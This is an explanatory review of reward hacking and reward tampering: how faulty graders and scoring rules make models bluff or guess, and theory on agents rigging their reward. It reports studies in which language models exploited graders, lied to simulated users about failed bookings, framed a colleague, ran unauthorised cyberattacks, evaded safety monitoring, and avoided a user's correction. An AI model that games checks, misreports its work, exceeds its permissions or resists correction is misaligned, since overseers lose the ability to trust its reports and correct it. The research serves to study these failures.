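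A grader with fewer errors can do more harm. A grader that accepted near misses on only one side of the right answer passed fewer wrong answers at the start than one that accepted them on both sides, but the models trained with it ended up worse. This is probably because the one-sided errors pushed them to overestimate or underestimate.

False negatives were much less damaging, even when they followed a pattern. One grader marked every answer in English as wrong, and at first nearly all the answers were in English. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese and then improved at the sums, though later than usual.

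These were artificial graders on a single kind of arithmetic problem, but *Checking the Checkers* reports similar failures with real ones. Some language models used as graders pass answers that merely open with a stock phrase. In one training run with such a grader, 94% of the outputs became "Thought Process:".

### Why right-or-wrong scoring rewards guessing

An accurate grader can still teach a model to guess. Suppose a right answer scores 1, "I don't know" scores 0 and an error costs c. If the model's chance of being right is p, guessing earns p − (1 − p)c on average. This is more than zero when

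p > c / (1 + c)

With a penalty of c = 1, guessing raises the expected score only if the model is more than 50% likely to be right, and with c = 9, only if it is more than 90% likely. Ordinary right-or-wrong scoring has c = 0, so any chance of being right is enough. A blind guess at someone's birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of being right, so on average it scores higher than "I don't know". With any penalty above 1/364 of a point, it would score lower on average.

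GRPO turns this incentive into lopsided updates. Suppose a model says "I don't know" seven times in a group of eight and guesses once. If the guess is wrong, all eight answers score 0 and nothing changes. If it is right, the guess gets an advantage of +2.65 and each "I don't know" gets −0.38. A lucky guess therefore makes guessing more likely compared with abstaining, while a wrong one never makes it less likely. This differs from the persistence of animals whose occasional rewards have stopped, because guessing still earns the model more than abstaining.

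Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that this kind of scoring helps explain why models keep making confident false statements. Of the ten widely used benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth gave partial credit, but perhaps less than for an answer rated fair despite containing falsehoods.

They propose telling the model to answer only if it is more than t confident, and taking off t/(1 − t) points for an error. Substituting this for c in the formula above gives a threshold of exactly t. (They list a penalty of 2 points for t = 0.75, but their formula gives 3.)

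Kalai and colleagues also trace errors to the first stage of training, when models learn to imitate a large body of text. Some facts, such as the birthdays of obscure people, follow no pattern a model could learn. If 20% of the birthdays in the text appear only once, they expect the model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong after this stage. The estimate assumes that the probabilities the model gives to its statements match how often such statements occur in the text. Reinforcement learning can then teach the model to admit ignorance or reward it for guessing.

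The argument about incentives is sound, but the paper includes no experiments comparing models trained under different scoring rules. A benchmark affects a model only if developers use similar scores as training rewards or to decide which version to release.

### When training produces bluffing

Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, did run such experiments. In one, a model has to say whether a program has a bug. If it says "buggy", it must also give an input on which the program fails, and it earns r if a check confirms this. No test can prove a program correct, so "correct" always earns b. On a program with a bug, "correct" is a bluff that pays b for certain, while an honest attempt pays r with probability p. Honesty earns more on average when

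pr / b > 1

For one of their models p was 0.735, so paying both answers equally would favour the bluff.

Bottman and Oblomkov tested this threshold in seven combinations of models and tasks, including code, mathematics and logic puzzles. No run with pr/b above 1 ended in collapse, which they define as honest answers on at most 20% of the relevant problems. But in runs just above the threshold, models often bluffed more at first. They learned to answer "correct" for programs without bugs, where it is the right answer, and this carried over to programs with bugs.

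Below the threshold, the outcome depended on whether the model could control its reward. Bottman and Oblomkov compared the usual checker with a "lottery" that rewarded honest attempts at random, with a probability equal to the model's initial success rate. Both gave the same average reward at first, but only the checker gave more as the model's attempts improved.

In a logic puzzle with pr/b = 0.95, all four models trained with the checker first bluffed more and then recovered, ending between 68% and 85% honest. Honesty collapsed in all four models trained with the lottery. With the checker, the success rate of honest attempts rose from 77% to about 86%, enough for honesty to earn more reward than bluffing. To recover, a model has to get good at honest attempts before it stops making them. On a harder version with pr/b = 0.92, no model trained with the checker recovered fully, but they ended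 between 20% and 47% honest, compared with almost zero with the lottery.

A larger reward for the honest answer doesn't always help. With pr/b = 3, two code models became good at finding bugs but also began to report bugs that weren't there. They recognized only 45% and 52% of correct programs as correct, down from 80% and 74% before training.

The same formula applies to "I don't know", with abstaining as the safe option. Bottman and Oblomkov trained a small model that got 70% of school mathematics problems right, so abstaining should give a higher average reward if the penalty for an error exceeds about 2.3 points. With a penalty of about 9, the model stopped answering almost entirely, even on problems it could solve. With a penalty of about 3, it kept answering, perhaps because its accuracy improved during training, though they ran no lottery to check this. A penalty that discourages guessing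 can therefore also teach a model to say "I don't know" when it could have answered correctly.

The models that bluffed on the logic puzzles could still tell whether a conclusion followed from the given facts. Before reinforcement learning, Bottman and Oblomkov fitted a simple classifier to detect this from the model's internal activity. In ten models that later collapsed, the classifier still ranked a random pair of puzzles, one whose conclusion followed and one whose didn't, in the right order 92% to 99% of the time. This suggests that training changed what the models reported more than what they represented, at least on these puzzles.

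### How often do current models guess?

The testing firm Artificial Analysis has a benchmark of factual questions, AA-Omniscience, on which models can decline to answer. Its main score, as described in Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations*, is right answers minus wrong ones, so c = 1 and guessing raises a model's expected score only when the model is more than 50% confident. The firm also publishes a "hallucination rate", which is the share of questions a model answered wrongly, rather than declined, among those it did not get right.

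This rate varies widely among leading models. In November 2026, Artificial Analysis reported 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra ("OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index..."). In October, it reported 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon ("Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1...").

It is tempting to read the high rates as the result of training that rewarded guessing. But the rate depends on how much a model knows as well as on how willing it is to guess. Imagine two models that both answer whenever they are more than 50% sure, and whose confidence is accurate:

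| | Questions it is 90% sure of | Questions it is 10% sure of | Right | Wrong | Declined | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less knowledgeable | 60 | 40 | 54 | 6 | 40 | 13% |
| More knowledgeable | 90 | 10 | 81 | 9 | 10 | 47% |

Both models follow the best possible rule for c = 1, yet the second model's rate is more than three times as high because it has fewer questions left to decline. A model can also get a low rate by declining nearly every question. MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, had the lowest rate, 1%, on one version of the Artificial Analysis leaderboard.

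A model may also give a wrong answer without guessing, because it learned a falsehood from its training text and is confident in it. A penalty for errors wouldn't make it abstain in that case. Developers can use examples and instructions to change how often a model declines to answer, without changing its reward. Leading models compete on many of the same benchmarks, so those benchmarks alone can't explain why one model's rate is 59% and another's is 4%. To isolate the effect of the reward, researchers would have to train copies of the same model with different penalties for errors, as Bottman and Oblomkov did on a small scale.

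## What changes when the agent can influence how reward is assigned?

The graders in the previous section made mistakes, but the models couldn't alter the graders. An agent that acts in the world may be able to influence the process that scores it. A robot rewarded for collecting cans can earn more reward by collecting more cans. It could also earn more without collecting more cans, by altering the program that computes its reward, giving that program false information, or changing the people whose feedback the program depends on.

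The US standards agency NIST uses the term *reward hacking* for training that ends in unintended solutions with high reward. The term covers both tampering with the reward process and the chess program that takes pieces but loses the game.

### The route that pays more

Suppose the can-collecting robot earns 3 per step on average by searching, and can instead make its counter rise by 10 per step without collecting anything. It uses Q-learning with a step size of 0.1. Its estimate for searching is 3, and its estimate for altering the count starts at 0. After n tries of altering the count, that second estimate is

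10(1 − 0.9ⁿ)

The estimate is 2.7 after three tries and 3.4 after four. From then on, a greedy robot alters the count at every step and collects no cans. If altering the count added only 2 per step, the estimate would never reach 3 and the robot would keep searching. The robot can control both kinds of reward, and the algorithm compares only the amounts.

The robot has to try altering the count before it can learn that doing so raises its reward. If its policy tries this with a probability of one in a million per step, the chance that it does so at least once in 100,000 steps is only about 10%. This is part of Turner's argument that we should not expect ordinary training to produce agents that want reward. But an agent that plans with a good model of its surroundings can predict the higher count without having tried it. Much of the theory is therefore about what a capable planner would have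 reason to do.

### Learning the goal while pursuing it

Designers often can't write down a good reward function, so they let the agent learn one from people's answers and corrections. An agent that tries to maximise reward while it is still learning the reward function may have a reason to steer what it learns. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with a child who asks a parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and treats the first answer as final. Banking is the easier way to earn reward, with a reward of 10 compared with 1 for medicine.

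In their formal version, the agent has a rule that gives the probability of each reward function R after a complete history h of actions and observations. It picks the policy π that maximises

V(π) = Σ_h P(h | π) Σ_R P(R | h) R(h)

The agent can raise this value by doing well under a given reward function, which raises R(h), or by making an easier reward function more likely, which changes P(R | h). The process is *riggable* if the policy can change the average reward function the agent expects to end up with. It is *uninfluenceable* if the right reward function depends only on facts about the environment, so the agent's actions can reveal it but not change it.

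The same child can be in either position, or somewhere in between, depending on the parents:

| What the child knows | What choosing a parent does | Learning process |
|---|---|---|
| The parents agree, but the child doesn't know on what | Reveals their shared answer | Uninfluenceable |
| Each parent is equally likely to give either answer, independently | Decides the career when they disagree, but the odds stay even | Unriggable, but still influenceable |
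| The mother will say banker and the father doctor | Decides the career | Riggable |

Armstrong and colleagues simulated this on a small grid where each step reduced the reward by 0.1, and they counted the mother's answer as the correct one. The agent knew that she would say banker and the father would say doctor, so it could have walked straight to the money for a total of 9.9. It went to ask her first because the banker's reward counted in full only after she answered. The detour reduced its total to 9.5, and it would have wasted steps under the doctor's reward too.

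When both parents would have answered "doctor", the agent avoided asking them. Its reward function therefore stayed half banker and half doctor, so taking the money earned it a nominal reward of 4.9, but only −0.1 under the correct reward function.

An unriggable process can fail too. With independent parents, the agent asked the father because he was nearer and averaged 2.45 by the mother's standard. An agent that treated only her answer as correct averaged 5.0.

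If we tell an agent to maximise the reward function that somebody wrote in an envelope an hour ago, it can't influence what is inside, but if the function will be written an hour from now, the agent can write it itself. As a remedy, Armstrong and colleagues suggest telling the agent to maximise the function that somebody *would have* written if nobody had switched the agent on. The agent can still write its own message, but that gives it no information about what that person would have written.

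If people can modify the learning process while the agent is running, the process is almost certainly riggable. Designers who want an uninfluenceable process therefore have to get a great deal right in advance.

### Removing the reason to tamper

Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, draw causal diagrams to work out what an agent has reason to influence. Squares stand for the agent's actions, diamonds for rewards and circles for everything else. A solid arrow means that one thing can affect another, and a dotted arrow into a square shows what the agent knows when it acts. The agent can have a reason to influence something, as a means to reward, only if a chain of arrows runs from an action through that thing to a reward. For the can-collecting robot, two of the chains are

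action → cans → reward

action → reward program → reward

If a design removes every chain through the reward program, the robot has no such reason to tamper with it. A remaining chain doesn't necessarily give the robot such a reason, because an arrow shows only that an effect is possible.

Everitt and colleagues distinguish two kinds of tampering. In *reward function tampering*, the agent changes the program that computes its reward, or the feedback that trains this program. In *input tampering*, the agent changes the information the program receives. For example, a self-driving car would be tampering with its input if it stopped early because a false position reading showed it at its destination.

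To prevent function tampering, an agent can judge its plans by the reward function it has now. An ordinary agent planning at time k maximises the sum of R(Sₜ; Θₜ), where Sₜ is the state at time t and Θₜ the settings of the reward function at that time. The alternative is to maximise

Σ R(Sₜ; Θₖ)

Suppose the robot has two steps left and a search brings in three cans. The robot could spend one step changing the program so that each can counts as 10 instead of 1.

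| Plan | Cans | Reward as the program will compute it | Reward by the present program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search twice | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Change the program, then search | 3 | 30 | 3 |

An ordinary planner changes the program. A planner that uses its present reward function has no reason to.

Such a planner may still resist correction, because a new reward function would later make it act against its current aims. Everitt and colleagues describe a grid where the agent is at first mistakenly rewarded for gathering rocks, and a user would switch the reward to diamonds. If the agent considers its future behaviour, its best plan is to avoid the user and gather rocks. If it plans as though it will always keep its current reward function, it gains nothing by avoiding the user, so it accepts the correction and gathers diamonds.

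The argument for this version assumes that the reward function does not affect the world directly, and that it scores states of the world and not its own future settings. The first assumption would fail if other agents could inspect the reward function before deciding whether to cooperate.

The other designs have requirements of their own:

| Design | What it protects | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
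| The agent infers the reward its user intends, and treats feedback as evidence | Reward function | A correct model of how feedback reflects intentions, including feedback that someone has corrupted |
| The agent uses the reward function that would have resulted from a fixed, safe policy | Reward function | Accurate predictions of what the user would have done |
| The reward depends on the whole history of actions and observations | Inputs | A policy that reliably does the task, and a reward function that recognises success from the history |
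| The reward depends on what the agent believes about the world | Inputs | Beliefs that track progress on the task, in a form the reward function can interpret |

The last design works because an agent can fake a sensor reading without changing its own beliefs. A robot that has faked an image of cans still believes that there are no cans, so it gets no reward for the image.

An agent that infers its user's intentions may also go too far in trying to learn them, for example by interrogating the user. Everitt and colleagues leave open how to choose a good reward function and how to turn the designs into practical algorithms.

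### Changing the people an agent serves

A news recommender rewarded for predicting clicks can do better by understanding its readers, by making their interests more predictable, or by driving away the readers it predicts badly. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, point out that an incentive to change the readers can exist without the algorithm responding to it. A system that considers only its next reward shouldn't try to change its readers, because the benefit comes later.

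In a simple test game, an agent repeatedly cooperates or defects without seeing its previous choice. Cooperating lowers the current reward by 0.5 and raises the next one by 1. An agent that maximizes only its current reward should defect, and ordinary policy gradient agents did.

Many of the agents cooperated once the researchers added *population-based training*, which trains many agents at once and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best. Each agent's updates still did not account for the future, but selection favoured agents that had benefited from their own earlier cooperation.

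Q-learning could fail even without such selection. In three of five runs, it kept cooperating 80% to 90% of the time. An agent's previous action also affects its reward, so an agent that usually repeats its last action mostly sees a reward of 0 when it cooperates and −0.5 when it defects. Cooperation therefore looks better, although at every step it earns 0.5 less than defecting would. A hidden cause misled the reader of the clinic's records in the same way.

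Krueger and colleagues simulated a news service in which showing an article always increased readers' interest in its topic. Population-based training made predictions accurate sooner, but it also made readers' interests drift faster and further. The audience typically narrowed to a single type of reader within a few hundred steps. The experiment shows that changing the training method can strengthen a system's influence on its users. It doesn't show how strong that influence is in real services, because the effect of articles on readers was built into the simulation.

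They also tried moving each agent between copies of its environment, so that another agent would benefit from its investments. This mostly stopped the cooperation in the small game but did not work well in the news service.

### Models trained on users' approval

Companies can also train a language model on its users' ratings. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct this way, using other language models to play the users and rate the replies. Some simulated users approved of replies that encouraged harmful habits. Others wanted a booking but couldn't see whether it had gone through.

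Within a few rounds of training, the model was encouraging the harmful habits and telling users that failed bookings had succeeded. In the booking conversations, it controlled the information that users based their ratings on. In another setting, it influenced the raters themselves by nudging undecided users towards a risky choice that would put them in a better mood for the rest of the conversation. Training also made Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters behave much worse.

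Even when only 2% of the users in the therapy-style conversations would reward harmful advice, the model learned to give that advice to them and behaved well with everyone else. The other 98% did little to prevent this, probably because the model read a description of each user before replying. It could learn what worked with one kind of person without changing how it treated the rest, much as an agent learns a different action for each state.

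Mixing in conventional safety data did little to reduce the harm, even when it made up 75% of the training data, but it improved the model's scores on standard safety tests. Removing conversations that another language model judged harmful helped in some settings. In the booking task, the model stopped lying about the result and instead steered users away from booking, which is harder to detect.

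No real people took part, and the conversations lasted only one or two turns. The experiments show what training on exploitable feedback can do, but they don't measure how many real users would give such feedback.

### Does exploitation spread to other behaviour?

Since then, most of the evidence has come from automatically graded tasks. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) reports that models from several developers exploited flaws in the scoring of its test tasks. The models disavowed cheating when asked, so they probably understood what the users wanted.

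In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) trained open models on programming problems whose graders had known flaws. In one experiment, they described the flaws in the prompt and asked the models not to exploit them. All four models learned to exploit them anyway under most training settings.

In a second experiment, the models learned about the flaws from about 70,000 invented documents, and the prompts didn't mention them. Both sizes of OLMo 3 learned to exploit the graders in both of their runs, while the two GPT-OSS models, which OpenAI had already trained further before releasing them, never did. The researchers then gave the OLMo models tests of other misbehaviour, including whether they would frame a colleague:

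| Model and run | Overall misalignment score | Framed a colleague |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 7B, run 1 | 12.8% | 65% |
| OLMo 3 7B, run 2 | 10.0% | 39% |
| OLMo 3 32B, run 1 | 6.3% | 25% |
| OLMo 3 32B, run 2 | 5.7% | 15% |

Most of the increase came from this one test. When the researchers repeated the training with the flaws removed, the larger model's score was clearly lower. The evidence for the smaller model is weaker, because its comparison run also drifted towards misbehaviour. The documents alone had raised the larger model's score before any reinforcement learning. When the researchers combined the documents with the prompts, the score of the largest GPT-OSS model fell. Exploiting a grader can therefore spread to other behaviour, but in these models it did so inconsistently.

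Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026) found a more severe effect in a much larger experiment at Anthropic, described in *Training a misaligned reward seeker*. They trained a model the size of Claude Opus on 80 of the company's own training environments that they knew were exploitable. In simulations, the resulting model carried out unauthorised cyberattacks to obtain an answer key, was willing to tamper with its own reward function and tried to get around safety monitoring. The checkpoint they started from never carried out such attacks.

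In tests with no obvious grader and no rewarded way to misbehave, the model appeared aligned. The researchers found no sign that it was trying to preserve itself, sabotage research or gain reward beyond the current task. This suggests it had learned to pursue a high score by almost any means, rather than to cause harm in general. This interpretation fits the finding by Højmark and colleagues that reinforcement learning made o3 side more with its grader.

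The comparison with the starting checkpoint can't by itself separate the effect of exploitable rewards from that of so much additional training. The experiment also differs from the one by Golechha and colleagues in model size and task variety, so we can't tell which of these made the misbehaviour more severe.

Qi and colleagues tentatively conclude that reward hacking in training contributed to recent security incidents. *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, by noze, reports that METR investigated one of these incidents and concluded in August 2026 that about 700 agents had joined an attack mainly to learn how their evaluation was scored.

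Developers may not notice such tendencies before they release a model. In its assessment of cybersecurity incidents, Anthropic wrote that its pre-release audits had given no warning of misalignment this severe, and that reducing reward hacking gets harder as models improve. It also found that a kind of biased reasoning had become less common in its newer models, and suggested that changes in training were responsible.

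*A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, December 2026) describes another sign of improvement, a report that OpenAI's and Anthropic's newest models are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. Less cheating is good for users, but it could have more than one cause. Højmark and colleagues warn that penalising misbehaviour may change only what a model believes its graders reward. Such a model would stop cheating wherever it expected a penalty, but might still cheat where it expected none.
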